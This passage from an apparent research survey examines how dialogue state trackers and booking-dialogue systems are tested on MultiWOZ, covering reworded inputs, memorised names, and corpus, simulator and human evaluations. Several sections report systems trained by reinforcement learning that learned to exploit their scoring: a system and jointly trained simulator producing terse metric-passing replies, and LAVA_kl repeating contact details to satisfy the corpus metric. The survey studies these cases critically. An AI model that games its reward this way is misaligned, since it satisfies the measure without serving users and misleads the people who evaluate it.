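| T5DST, with machine paraphrases | – | 70.8% |
| T5DST, with human paraphrases | – | 73.3% |

Accuracy tended to fall further as the wording moved away from the original. SGP-DST's accuracy fell most on services it had trained on, from 80.1% to 60.7%. It had apparently learned the exact phrases of those schemas, and the original test could not reveal this because it uses the same phrases.

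Lee and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, schema sensitivity. For each turn $t$, one takes the tracker's accuracy under each of the five wordings, divides the standard deviation $s_t$ by the mean $\bar x_t$, and averages over the set of turns $T$:

$$SS=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{s_t}{\bar x_t}.$$

T5DST scored 40.4% and SGP-DST 51.9%, where lower is better. With joint goal accuracy, which is either 0 or 1 at each turn, the measure is not fully independent of whether predictions are correct, although the team describes it that way. A turn that the tracker gets right under four of the five wordings adds 0.56 to the sum, while a turn it gets right under only one adds 2.24, even though the standard deviation is the same. T5DST's advantage may therefore come partly from its higher accuracy.

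These results show that a tracker built on a pre-trained language model can lose about ten points when part of its input is reworded without changing the meaning. It is uncertain how far this applies to response templates. A schema tells the tracker which slots exist, so its wording may matter more than the phrasing of one question. But users never see the schema, so rewording it cannot change what they say, whereas rewording a response could.

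### Protecting a tracker from new wording

The most direct way to protect a tracker from new templates is to give it the system's dialogue acts instead of its sentences, as the 2018 design did. New templates then don't change the system's side of the input. This requires a system that produces acts, and therefore training data labelled with acts, which Gao and colleagues dropped because of the cost.

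It also discards information. All three templates in the restaurant example express request(area), so a tracker given only the act cannot resolve which area "the second one" refers to. A designer can add the list of options to the act, as the 2013 organisers did with acts for example answers, but must remember to do this whenever a template suggests an answer.

No one seems to have measured how much accuracy this protects when templates change. In *CrossWOZ*, a rule-based tracker that uses acts scored 71.3% and TRADE scored 36.1%, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using acts, because the rule-based tracker was also given the correct acts and the correct previous state. When the system and the simulator exchanged acts instead of sentences, 34.6% of dialogues finished, compared with 23.6% when both used templates. That 11-point difference includes parsing errors by both the system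 and the simulator, so it overstates what the tracker alone could gain.

A developer who keeps a word-level tracker can train it on more varied sentences. *SynthDST* (2024) makes these easier to produce by using templates that depend only on the dialogue act and fit any domain. It has two to four templates for each of 11 system acts and 11 user acts. An earlier method needed more than 200 templates because it had a separate one for each combination of domain, act and slot. *SynthDST* is designed to create training dialogues for domains with few labelled examples, and two to four phrasings per act is still a narrow range.

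The schema experiment gives the best figures on the value of varied training. Lee and colleagues paraphrased the schemas by translating them into Mandarin, Korean and Japanese and back. Training on these paraphrases recovered 4.2 of the 10.6 points that SGP-DST had lost and 6.8 of the 8.6 that T5DST had lost, and it required only a translation program and longer training. Training on human paraphrases recovered all the lost points, but creating and checking that dataset took about a month. The human paraphrases also gave the trackers an advantage, because the trackers had probably already seen the test wording for services that occur in both the training and test data.

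A third option is to adapt the sentences to whoever has to understand them. Ohashi and Higashinaka trained a GPT-2 generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward for sentences from which a parser could recover the intended acts. If $A$ is the set of intended acts, $A'$ the set the parser recovers and $U$ the sentence, the reward is

$$R=r(A,A')-\beta\log\frac{\pi(U\mid A)}{\rho(U\mid A)}.$$

The first term is the F1 score between the two sets, weighted towards rare acts. The second is a penalty that keeps the new generator $\pi$ close to the original $\rho$. Over about 61,000 generated sentences, F1 rose from 84.0 to 89.8 with MILU and from 83.6 to 90.7 with BERT, while BLEU fell. But the researchers used the same parser for the reward and the final score, so the generator may have learned wording that suits that particular parser. They left tests with people for later. A team that trained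 its generator this way and then evaluated it with the same parser in the simulator could see success rise without any benefit to users.

Teams still need to test again after a change of wording, whichever of these methods they use. Running 1,000 simulated dialogues takes little effort, but a lower score may only mean that the simulator's parser does not know the new sentences. Before blaming the tracker, a team can check for this by measuring how often the parser recovers the right acts from those sentences, as Ohashi and Higashinaka did. Conversations with people are the surest check, and the number needed depends on the size of the effect. A few dozen per version would be enough to detect a fall from 81% to 43%, but detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,100 per version.

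## 2020 to 2022: recorded tests with altered user turns

From 2020, several teams made controlled changes to the user's turns in recorded MultiWOZ dialogues, corrected the labels to match, and scored the trackers again. Everything else stayed the same, so one can trace a drop in accuracy to those changes. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the system's turns.

How a team chooses the altered sentences affects what the test can measure. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019), an early example, generated paraphrases by machine and kept only those that changed the model's prediction. People then relabelled them, because "are the roads snowy" does not mean quite the same as "are the roads icy". A test set like this can reveal weak points but not how often users would encounter them. The later studies mostly altered turns without first checking whether the model would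 fail.

### How CoCo alters a turn

*CoCo* starts from two similarities between the training and test sets of MultiWOZ. Nearly all the names in the test set also occur in the training data (98.4% of hotel names, for example), and users combine slots in almost the same proportions in both. When test users give the number of people for a restaurant booking, food makes up only 1.6% of the other slots in the same message, so a tracker rarely has to handle a request for a table for eight at a Chinese restaurant.

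Suppose the user has already asked for a restaurant in the centre, and the recorded message asks for British food at 18:00. CoCo alters the message as follows.

1. It takes the slots that this turn adds, food = British and time = 18:00.
2. It drops, changes and adds slots at random. Here it drops the time, changes British to Korean and adds people = 8. One list supplies the new values, and another determines which slots may occur together. The "rare" version of the second list allows only combinations that are uncommon in the corpus.
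3. A T5 language model, trained on MultiWOZ, reads the clerk's last sentence and the new slots and writes several candidate messages.
4. One filter rejects candidates that leave out a required value, such as the eight people. A BERT classifier rejects candidates that mention an extra slot, such as a time.
5. A program updates the state label to area = centre, food = Korean and people = 8.

If no candidate passes the filters, a variant called CoCo+ keeps the original sentence and only swaps its values.

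The team tested TRADE, SimpleTOD (based on GPT-2) and TripPy (based on BERT). TripPy copies values from the user's message, the system's message or its own earlier state. With CoCo+ and rare combinations, TRADE's joint goal accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. TripPy held up best of the three, but its accuracy still fell from 61.3% to 35.5%.

TRADE's score of 18.6% overstates how well it handled altered turns. Of that score, 13.8 points came from turns that CoCo does not alter because they add nothing to the dialogue state. On the turns CoCo could alter, TRADE's contribution to the score fell from 35.6 points to 4.8, a loss of about 87% of its correct answers.

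Bad labels do not explain the fall. Three people checked 100 original turns and CoCo's versions of them. By majority vote, the label matched the message in 85% of the original turns and 96% of those with rare combinations. They found 87% of the original messages human-like, compared with 82% of those with rare combinations. With 100 turns, that difference could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear how often real users would write such messages. The workers who played the tourists saw their goals one part at a time, which may be why they seldom gave the food and the party size in the same message. Someone planning a real dinner might often give both at once. Until that frequency is known, 18.6% can't serve as an estimate of live accuracy.

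### Values, combinations or wording

CoCo changes the values, the combination of slots and the wording together, so the headline figure doesn't show which of these changes the trackers fail on. In the team's other experiments, replacing only the values lowered scores by up to 11.8 points when the new values appeared in the MultiWOZ test set but not in its training set. Values from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotel names from Wikipedia, lowered scores by about 10 points more. New values alone could therefore account for roughly two thirds of the largest fall.

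Slot combinations seem to matter too, since accuracy fell further as they became rarer. In a separate comparison, TripPy scored 42.3% with all of CoCo's steps and 50.4% without the step that adds slots, while TRADE scored 26.2% and 30.4%. But an added slot usually comes with a new value, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the combination from the effect of the value. Adding slots with familiar values would separate them.

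The team reworded user messages by translating them into German and back, and no tracker lost more than 2 points. The test was mild because the program kept the original message if no paraphrase contained all the required values. Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Know Thy Strengths* that trackers lose much more when a paraphrase shares few words with the original.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *RADDLE*, had crowdworkers rewrite the user messages and told them to keep the slot values unchanged. SOLOIST, the GPT-2 model with extra dialogue training, had a joint goal accuracy of 53.2% on the original messages, 40.3% on paraphrases, 38.2% on wordier versions, 37.2% on shorter ones and 22.7% on messages with typos. So changes in wording alone can lower accuracy by about 13 points or more, at least when a model has only 50 training dialogues per domain, as each model did here.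 A fully trained tracker would probably lose less.

The same benchmark also measured the effect on task success. When typos appeared in 80% of the restaurant test examples, SOLOIST's success rate fell from 53% to 24%. BLEU fell only from 12.2 to 10.8, because the model still produced ordinary clerk-like sentences, but about the wrong restaurants. Peng and colleagues conclude that state tracking is the main bottleneck.

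### Memorised names

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Matters*, changed only the values, but did so throughout the dialogue instead of in one turn. They tested three trackers of similar design, TRADE, MERET and LCDSG. When every replaceable value was swapped, MERET fell from 50.91% to 16.27%, and the other two fell by about as much. MERET's score is close to CoCo's lowest, but this test is harsher because each swapped value can cause an error that persists.

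TRADE first predicts whether a slot has a value and then generates the value. With all values swapped, the first step stayed about 97% accurate, but the accuracy of the generated values fell from 89% to 57%. For example, the tracker still detected that the user had named a departure station but often generated the wrong one.

Many of the new values were already familiar to the trackers, because Huang and colleagues drew them from MultiWOZ's own list. The swap changed how often each one occurred. "Cambridge" made up 46.8% of train departures in the original test set and 3.7% after the swap, and the F1 score for "Cambridge" fell from 0.956 to 0.321. This would happen if the tracker had learned to write "Cambridge" whenever its confidence was low, which would often be right in a corpus about Cambridge. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* makes a similar point about train destinations,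 half of which are Cambridge. It warns that the test set hides memorisation because it has the same bias, and reports a 29% drop with unseen names.

A tracker that copies from the text should be less prone to this. *TripPy* (2020), which introduced the tracker of that name, replaced values until about 84% of the distinct slot-value pairs in the MultiWOZ test set were new. It argues that unseen values are not the main reason some slots are hard, since the film slot in a cinema corpus did comparatively well with every title unseen. Its replacements were plausible names of the right kind, whereas *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data* (2022) added a test set in which a hotel may have a street's name and a train stop a restaurant's. Hiding some values in the system's sentences helped a tracker much more on this set than on one with consistent replacements, which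 suggests that the tracker had partly learned which names belong to which domain.

### When the restaurants change

Values also change after a system goes into use, as restaurants open, close or change their menus. *Addressing Domain Changes in Task-oriented Conversational Agents through Dialogue Adaptation* (Labruna and Magnini, 2023) altered the MultiWOZ database and used a BERT model to fill new values into the test dialogues. Removing old values roughly halved the joint goal accuracy of both TRADE and TripPy, and so did adding new ones.

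Raising the share of new values from 25% to 100% lowered performance by only a couple more points. Labruna and Magnini explain that their procedure does not guarantee that every database change reaches the dialogues. Another possible reason is that, at every level, the procedure blanked out all the values and replaced them with random picks from BERT's top ten predictions. Much of the loss may therefore come from this replacement, which happens even when few restaurants have changed.

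They also checked whether the replies in the recorded dialogues remained true when the restaurant database changed. Removing half of the restaurants lowered the share of correct replies by up to 27 points, while increasing their number by half lowered it by only 3. Removals had a larger effect because a reply that recommends a restaurant becomes false when that restaurant closes, but stays true when another opens. A model that fills in names from the current database avoids the retraining that a model with memorised replies would need.

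### Strengths that joint goal accuracy hides

Cho and colleagues combined several alterations in one toolkit, CheckDST, and ran it on five trackers. CheckDST takes its paraphrases and speech disfluencies from LAUG, an earlier toolkit presented in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020). LAUG's paraphrases change 74% of the words. Its disfluencies include hesitations and self-corrections, such as asking for Liverpool and then saying "sorry, I mean Cambridge". To create unseen names, CheckDST scrambles the letters of existing ones, so Cambridge might become "mbadgceir".

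An accuracy score on altered turns can miss inconsistency, because a tracker may gain some turns while losing others. CheckDST therefore counts a turn only if the tracker gets both versions right. If $f(z_i)$ is 1 when the tracker gets the state right for the original turn $z_i$, and $\tilde z_i$ is the altered turn, then

$$\text{cJGA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z_i)\,f(\tilde z_i).$$

This score can never exceed ordinary joint goal accuracy, so the difference between the two does not measure a drop in accuracy on the altered turns. The last three columns show this score divided by ordinary joint goal accuracy, which gives the share of a tracker's correct answers that remain correct after the alteration.

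| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Survive paraphrase | Survive disfluency | Survive scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy (copies spans) | 62.3% | 58% | 44% | 26% |
| ConvBERT-DG (copies spans) | 62.0% | 58% | 48% | 26% |
| BART-DST (generates text) | 52.5% | 82% | 70% | 19% |
| SOLOIST (generates text) | 54.8% | 81% | 70% | 20% |
| MUPPET-DST (generates text) | 54.9% | 83% | 71% | 14% |

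The two trackers that lead on the standard test perform worst on new wording. They do better with unseen names, but no tracker keeps more than about a quarter of its correct answers when the names are unseen. Cho and colleagues say the copying trackers also have an unfair advantage on the standard test, because their code includes a list of fixes for typos in the training data. A developer who picked TripPy over SOLOIST for its 7.5-point lead could easily end up with the tracker that handles users' own phrasing worse.

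Developers usually train for several passes through the data and keep the version with the best accuracy on validation dialogues from the same corpus, but that version may not be the most robust. Cho and colleagues tested versions from throughout training and found that joint goal accuracy kept rising after the second pass, while several of the robustness scores levelled off or fell. Stopping early therefore traded some accuracy on the corpus for better robustness.

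In the scrambled-name test, an early version of BART-DST copied the made-up restaurant name "osdi jkal" correctly, but a later one wrote "osjkal". TripPy found the same name after one training pass, but its final version left the slot empty. When the copying trackers got an answer right early in training and wrong later, the later answer was empty more than 80% of the time. With more training, they had apparently learned not to treat unfamiliar strings as restaurant names.

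Ye, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Challenge in Dialog State Tracking*, tried to define formally when a user's message is outside the training distribution, given that a message has several labels and depends on the dialogue so far. They tested SimpleTOD, TripPy and TRADE on MultiWOZ 2.3. According to their code repository, *DST OOD*, some test turns came from the original corpus and they generated others. Every tracker's performance dropped "considerably".

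*Review Report*, which appears to concern this study, questions whether an unseen combination of meanings counts as out of distribution. If users choose food and party size independently, some pairs will be missing from any finite corpus by chance. The same doubt applies to CoCo's rare combinations. More data of the same kind would eventually cover pairs missing by chance, but it would not help with requests that the collection method discouraged.

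### Does training on altered turns carry over?

Altered turns can also serve as training data. The CoCo team added CoCo+ dialogues to the training set, with new values that differed from those in the test. TripPy's score on rare combinations rose from 35.5% to 56.2%, and its score on the original test set rose from 61.3% to 62.6%. Labruna and Magnini also trained TripPy on dialogues with their changed restaurants, which raised its score from 26% to 40%. In both cases, though, the same procedure produced the training and test alterations.

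Liu, Takanobu and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to other alterations. They trained parsers on all four of LAUG's alterations, then on three at a time, leaving out a different one each time. The table gives the BERT parser's F1 score for dialogue acts, which was 93.4 on unaltered messages.

| Training data | Word changes | Paraphrases | Speech recognition errors | Disfluency |
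|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 91.0 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 86.0 |
| With the other three alterations | 90.9 | 88.6 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| With all four | 92.2 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 92.7 |

Training on three of the alterations barely improved performance on the fourth. Training on disfluent speech is therefore unlikely to help with recognition errors, even though both come from speech. Self-corrections caused most of the harm from disfluency, and a parser can probably learn that pattern from examples without becoming more robust in general.

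The team then asked people to speak 240 requests in their own words and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. The BERT parser scored 65.2, far below its average of 87.0 on the four altered sets. Training on altered data raised this to 69.1, closing only a small part of the gap. Varied wording contributed to 21 of the parser's errors before this training and 20 after it.

Broader training may carry over better to altered turns. Cho and colleagues first trained a BART model on eight language tasks without any dialogue, such as recognising paraphrases and copying exact phrases, and then on MultiWOZ. Although the training included no altered turns, the model kept about 83% of its correct answers under paraphrase and 75% under disfluency. Scrambled names remained as hard as before, and the model kept 20% of its correct answers on them.

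### What a fixed user leaves out

In all these tests, the user still can't react to the system, so the scores don't reflect how errors would be repaired or compound. CoCo also puts each altered message after the clerk's original replies. A live user who writes in an unfamiliar way would do so from the first message, and the system's earlier replies would already have been affected. The method is good at finding inputs that a tracker interprets incorrectly, but much less useful for estimating how many bookings would fail as a result.

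### Language-model trackers

The scores above are for models from 2019 to 2022, most of them tiny by current standards, and shouldn't be used to judge newer ones. There is little direct evidence on large language models, because few researchers seem to have tested them on these altered test sets.

In a related test, *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025), a second person joins the conversation while the model has to track only the first person's requests. Language models sometimes lost values they had got right in the original dialogue, such as the hotel name "Warkworth House". *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tested disfluent speech, though not slot tracking. Models that take speech directly averaged 0.82, compared with 0.97 for people. Another system transcribed the speech with Whisper and passed the text to GPT-4o, now an old model. It was about as accurate when speakers revised what they were saying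 as it was on normal speech. For the 2020 parsers, by contrast, self-corrections were the most harmful kind of disfluency.

Tracking errors may also be a less important cause of failure than they were. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gave language models one lasting constraint per dialogue and found that they most often failed by recalling the constraint correctly but not following it in the reply. Joint goal accuracy would count such a turn as correct, whether or not the dialogue had been altered.

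## 2022: evidence that recorded tests can also understate a system

Most of the tests described so far suggest that scores on recorded dialogues overstate a system's ability. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that such scores understate the ability of newer models. They tested three systems on the MultiWOZ recordings and then with a simulated user that could react to the systems' replies. All three completed more tasks with the simulated user.

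### A reasonable question and the wrong answer

In the paper's example of policy mismatch, a user asks for an Indian restaurant. In the recorded dialogue, the human clerk finds five and asks about the price range, and the user answers that expensive would be great. The system under test also finds five but asks about the area, which is equally sensible because either answer would shorten the list. The user's recorded reply is still that expensive would be great.

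The question lowers the system's BLEU score, and it can also lower the success rate if the system asks it at the only turn suitable for naming a venue. Cheng and colleagues add that an incoherent history affects later replies. The history can become incoherent when a test keeps the system's own replies in its input instead of replacing them with the clerk's, because the user then seems to ignore what the system said.

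As a sign that mismatch is common, they point out that MTTOD, one of the three systems, had an overall BLEU score of 19.47, but 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. This is weak evidence, because a reply that asks the clerk's question in different words can also score close to zero.

Their coherence score is more direct. They trained a BERT classifier to tell real neighbouring turns from pairs with a randomly chosen reply, and averaged its confidence over each dialogue. Recorded human dialogues scored 93.1. When the team put the systems' replies between the recorded user turns, the scores fell to between 82.7 and 83.7. In one such dialogue, the system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the user answers, "I want to arrive by 12:45."

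### A simulator that keeps a list of unfinished goals

The simulator is a small T5 language model. It takes the unfinished part of the user goal, followed by the conversation so far, and generates a set of user acts and then a sentence. After each exchange, a program uses both sides' acts to remove completed items from the goal. The conversation ends when no items remain, when either side says goodbye or thanks, or when it runs too long.

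This design keeps the agenda of the older simulators but replaces their hand-written rules with a learned model. Cheng and colleagues could train the model directly on MultiWOZ because the corpus includes the goals that the original workers received.

They then trained the simulator and MTTOD together by reinforcement learning. In each round they drew 200 goals from the training set and ran 400 dialogues, updating one model during the first half and the other during the second. The reward was 1 for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failure.

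| System | Corpus inform | Simulator inform | Corpus success | Simulator success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9% | 95.1% | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 92.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| MTTOD | 94.3% | 94.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| MTTOD after joint training | – | 98.0% | – | 97.1% |

MTTOD led on the corpus and UBAR led with the simulator, but UBAR's one-point lead could easily be chance if each test had about 1,000 dialogues. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the systems hardly differ. The gains of 5.6 to 9.2 points in success are too large to be chance.

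The inform rates suggest a different cause from the one in the restaurant example. If systems lost points because they asked the "wrong" question and missed the moment to name a venue, a reactive user should have raised the inform rate, but it rose only for UBAR and fell slightly for the other two. All three systems improved on the second half of the success measure. They supplied every requested detail in 94–97% of the dialogues with a suitable venue, up from 87–91%. Unlike a recorded user, a simulated user can repeat an unanswered request, which may explain much of the gain. The paper doesn't report how often the simulator repeated requests.

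### Was MultiWOZ nearly solved?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that MultiWOZ might be solved, given a success rate of 97.1%, and call for harder datasets. That figure averages five training runs, which ranged from 95.7% to 98.5%, so it does not depend on one lucky run. The problem with the result is the simulated user that the system talked to.

The simulator learned from the same corpus as the systems, so its requests are worded like those in their training data. The conversations were also more regular than human ones. MTTOD's dialogues with the simulator scored 97.1 for coherence, compared with 93.1 for the human recordings. On a second score, which measures how predictable each reply is to a GPT-2 model (lower means more predictable), the human clerks scored 1.44 and the systems about 0.8 with the simulator. Cheng and colleagues present this score as a measure of fluency and attribute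 the clerks' poor result to their varied language, which real users would also produce.

Joint training makes the problem worse, because the reward also trained the simulator to make dialogues succeed, which it could do by becoming an easier user. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* warned in 2019 that two agents trained together may exploit the task. The rise from 91.0% to 97.1% therefore reflects changes in both the system and the simulated user. Testing the retrained MTTOD with the original simulator would have separated the two effects, but the paper with these results reports no such test.

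One published dialogue shows the kind of exchange that the system and simulator had learned to accept. The simulated user asks for an expensive restaurant in any area and requests its postcode and phone number before any restaurant has been named. The system answers, "Cote is cb21uf", followed by a phone number. Cote is the restaurant and cb21uf is its postcode. The reply contains the items that the scoring program checks for, and nothing in it would lead the simulator to reject it. A person could probably work out the reply, but might well ask what it meant.

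The team tried to prevent such replies by adding either the predictability score or the coherence score to the reward. Over five runs each, success averaged 90.8% with the predictability score and 88.8% with the coherence score, no better than before reinforcement learning, and single runs fell as low as 79.6%.

No people tested these systems for the paper, so the result supports only the narrower claim that current systems could complete nearly all MultiWOZ tasks with a cooperative user who writes like the MultiWOZ workers.

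### Falls in 2020, rises in 2022

In 2020, Takanobu and colleagues found falls of 12 to 42 points when they tested older systems with an agenda-based simulator and a success measure based on dialogue acts. Cheng and colleagues tested pre-trained systems with a learned simulator, and used the corpus definitions of inform and success in both tests. Any of these differences could help explain why the results differ.

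In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) tested four systems on the corpus, with ConvLab's agenda-based simulator (1,000 dialogues each), and with paid workers (400 dialogues each). Their results make it possible to rule out the simulator as the whole explanation.

| System | Corpus success | Simulated success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
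| AuGPT | 67.2% | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| LAVA_kl | 94.8% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 25.9% | 55.3% |

AuGPT, an end-to-end model built on GPT-2 and trained on two additional dialogue corpora, ranked last on the corpus but first with both kinds of user. Under the same simulator and definition of success, its score rose by 16 points from the corpus test, while the other three systems' scores fell, one of them by 55 points.

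A recorded user can lower a system's corpus score by being unable to answer an unexpected question or repeat a request, but can also raise it by carrying on as if every reply had been fine. LAVA_kl benefits from the second error because it was trained by reinforcement learning with the corpus success rate as the reward. In a dialogue that Lubis and colleagues reproduce, the user asks whether a hotel has a certain star rating, and LAVA_kl gives its phone number and postcode. The user then asks for something in a particular price range and gets the address again. The corpus metric counts this dialogue as a complete success because every requested detail appears somewhere in it.

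Corpus tests seem to overstate some systems and understate others. UBAR, PPTOD, MTTOD and AuGPT, all pre-trained end-to-end models that predict their own dialogue state in both tests, scored higher in the interactive one. So did SOLOIST when people tested it in 2020. The three systems in the table above whose scores fell take the correct state from the labels in the corpus test, but with live users they depended on a separate tracker with a joint goal accuracy of about 52%. Losing the correct state cannot fully explain the lower scores, since DAMD and TSCP predicted their own state in 2020 and still scored lower with the simulator. However, neither of those was pre-trained on general text. A live user's second attempt can help a model that handles varied language well, but it may only give a weaker model more chances to make mistakes.

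A third error comes from the scoring program and is unrelated to mismatch. Nekvinda and Dušek had found that even the human clerks' replies score below 100%. With the script that Lubis and colleagues used, those replies scored only 82.3%. This error may account for some of the gap between AuGPT's corpus score and its human score. It cannot explain the rises that Cheng and colleagues found if, as they report, they scored both tests the same way.

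The human scores may also be too high, because the workers judged success for themselves, a practice that had inflated scores by 9 to 27 points in the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge. AuGPT's human score would have to be inflated by more than 23 points to erase its advantage over the corpus score. That is possible but near the top of the range, and the simulated result also suggests that the corpus test understated the system.

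### Training on one simulator, testing on another

A system may learn behaviour that works only with the simulator it was trained with, and testing it with a different simulator can reveal this. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, using an agenda-based simulator and a neural one. The neural simulator was trained on about 1,600 restaurant dialogues from the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge and produced whole sentences. They trained five policies with each simulator for 4,000 dialogues and tested all ten policies with both simulators.

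They also tested four selected policies with people, in 250 dialogues each. The simulator columns below show averages over five policies, and the last column shows results for the two selected policies from each side.

| Training simulator | Success with neural simulator | Success with agenda-based simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 96.6% | 94.0% | 91.8%, 93.4% |
| Agenda-based | 45.5% | 99.5% | 90.0%, 88.5% |

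Policies trained with the agenda-based simulator failed more than half the time when tested with the neural one. With people, the two selected policies succeeded in 89.3% of the pooled dialogues, compared with 92.6% for those trained with the neural simulator, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level. This comparison slightly favors the agenda-based side because the better of its two policies had reached 71.5% with the neural simulator, well above the average. Even so, testing with the neural simulator greatly exaggerated the harm of training with the agenda-based one.

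As training with the neural simulator increased from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, average success with that simulator rose from 95.4% to 96.6%, while success with the agenda-based simulator fell from 97.3% to 94.0%. Kreyssig and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting to the neural simulator. The policy that performed best with people had trained for 1,000 dialogues, though its lead over the next-best policy could have been due to chance.

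*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* extended the check to six simulators for the restaurant domain of MultiWOZ. Three followed an agenda and three learned their behaviour from the corpus. The simulators also differed in how they worded their sentences. The researchers trained one system with each simulator and ran 200 dialogues between each system and each simulator. Then 100 workers talked to each system and reported whether it had solved their problem, with half a point for a partial solution.

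| Training simulator | Success with that simulator | Average over all six | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, end to end | 77.0% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

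The end-to-end simulator produced the worst system by every measure. Among the other five systems, success with the training simulator correlated negatively with the human results (−0.76), while average success over all six simulators correlated positively (0.80). Five systems are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the contrast supports the paper's advice to test with several simulators when people are not available.

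Learned simulators did worse here but better in the 2018 study, so learning from data does not guarantee a useful simulator. The researchers found that their learned simulators seldom asked whether anything else was available, a request for which the agenda had an explicit rule, so systems trained with them got little practice at handling it. But the tests with unfamiliar simulators were again too harsh. The system trained with the learned simulator that used retrieved sentences succeeded in 23% to 30% of its dialogues with the three agenda-based simulators, while people gave it a success rate of 82.3%.

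A third study, *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022), built a simulator on a compact version of GPT-2 and used it to improve a GPT-2 dialogue system already trained on MultiWOZ. Across three training runs, average success with this simulator rose from 73.6% to 80.2%. Success rose from 79.1% to 80.1% with the agenda-based simulator, and from 72.1% to 73.3% on the corpus. About a sixth of the gain carried over to each of these other tests, and a change of one point may be noise.

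Training with the agenda-based simulator did even less. Average success with that same simulator rose by 0.2 points, and corpus success fell by 2.4.

Five graders then read 100 dialogues per system and scored success from 0 to 2. The system trained with the GPT-2 simulator scored 1.84 and the original scored 1.73, a barely significant difference. All of these dialogues were with the GPT-2 simulator rather than with people, so the retrained system was tested with the same simulator it had trained on.

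The same problem arises with current language models. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with the simulator used to train it, and from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Yet when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the first assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the second.

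The unfamiliar simulator overstated performance here, whereas the earlier ones had understated it. It ranked the two assistants correctly but showed a 12-point gain that people did not notice. This is possibly because the language models that scored these conversations had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses they score highly. The tasks were open-ended, and results might differ for bookings.

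Two other studies from 2026 report gains across many simulators. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine user models that neither had seen in training. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) found improvements with all six simulators it tested, although one was so strict that it almost never accepted the untrained systems. Such results make it unlikely that a system has merely adapted to the peculiarities of one simulator. They are weaker evidence that the gains would extend to people, because simulators built on language models may share behaviors that people lack.

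### Estimating live performance from a fixed corpus

Lubis and colleagues wanted a score that needs no user but avoids the mismatch. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded decisions without trying new ones. Its central part is a critic, a model that estimates how well a dialogue will turn out if the system gives a certain reply and then continues as it normally would.

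Let $s_t$ be the situation at turn $t$, which includes the user's message, the dialogue state and the user's goal. Let $a_t$ be the reply and $\pi$ the system under evaluation. The reward $r_t$ is 1 at the end of a successful recorded dialogue and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is a factor that can give less weight to later rewards. Training pushes the critic $Q$ towards

$$Q(s_t,a_t)= r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big).$$

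For each recorded turn, the program takes the clerk's reply $a_t$ and the situation $s_{t+1}$ that followed it. It then gets the reply the system would give in that new situation and uses the critic's current estimate for that reply as part of the target. The team repeated this over 100,000 sampled dialogues for each system. The final score is the average estimate at the start of the test dialogues.

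The system's reply always follows a coherent human conversation, and the calculation never pairs it with a user turn that responded to something else. The corpus metric counted the hotel dialogue as a success, but the critic's estimate fell from 0.47 to 0.41 as LAVA_kl kept giving addresses and phone numbers.

The drawback of this method is that the critic has no data on how users respond to the system's own replies. Its estimate for each reply is based on similar ones that clerks gave. If no clerk wrote anything similar, the estimate may be far too high, a known weakness of offline reinforcement learning. To guard against this, the team computed each estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off and kept the lowest.

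The critic gave the human clerks 52.7, AuGPT 52.5, LAVA+PLAS 51.8, and HDSA and LAVA_kl both about 49. These scores can only rank systems, not estimate their success rates, since people put AuGPT at 91% and HDSA at 55%. The corpus metric's worst mistake was ranking LAVA_kl first. The critic corrected this by ranking it last, but that may be an overcorrection, because people found LAVA_kl as successful as LAVA+PLAS.

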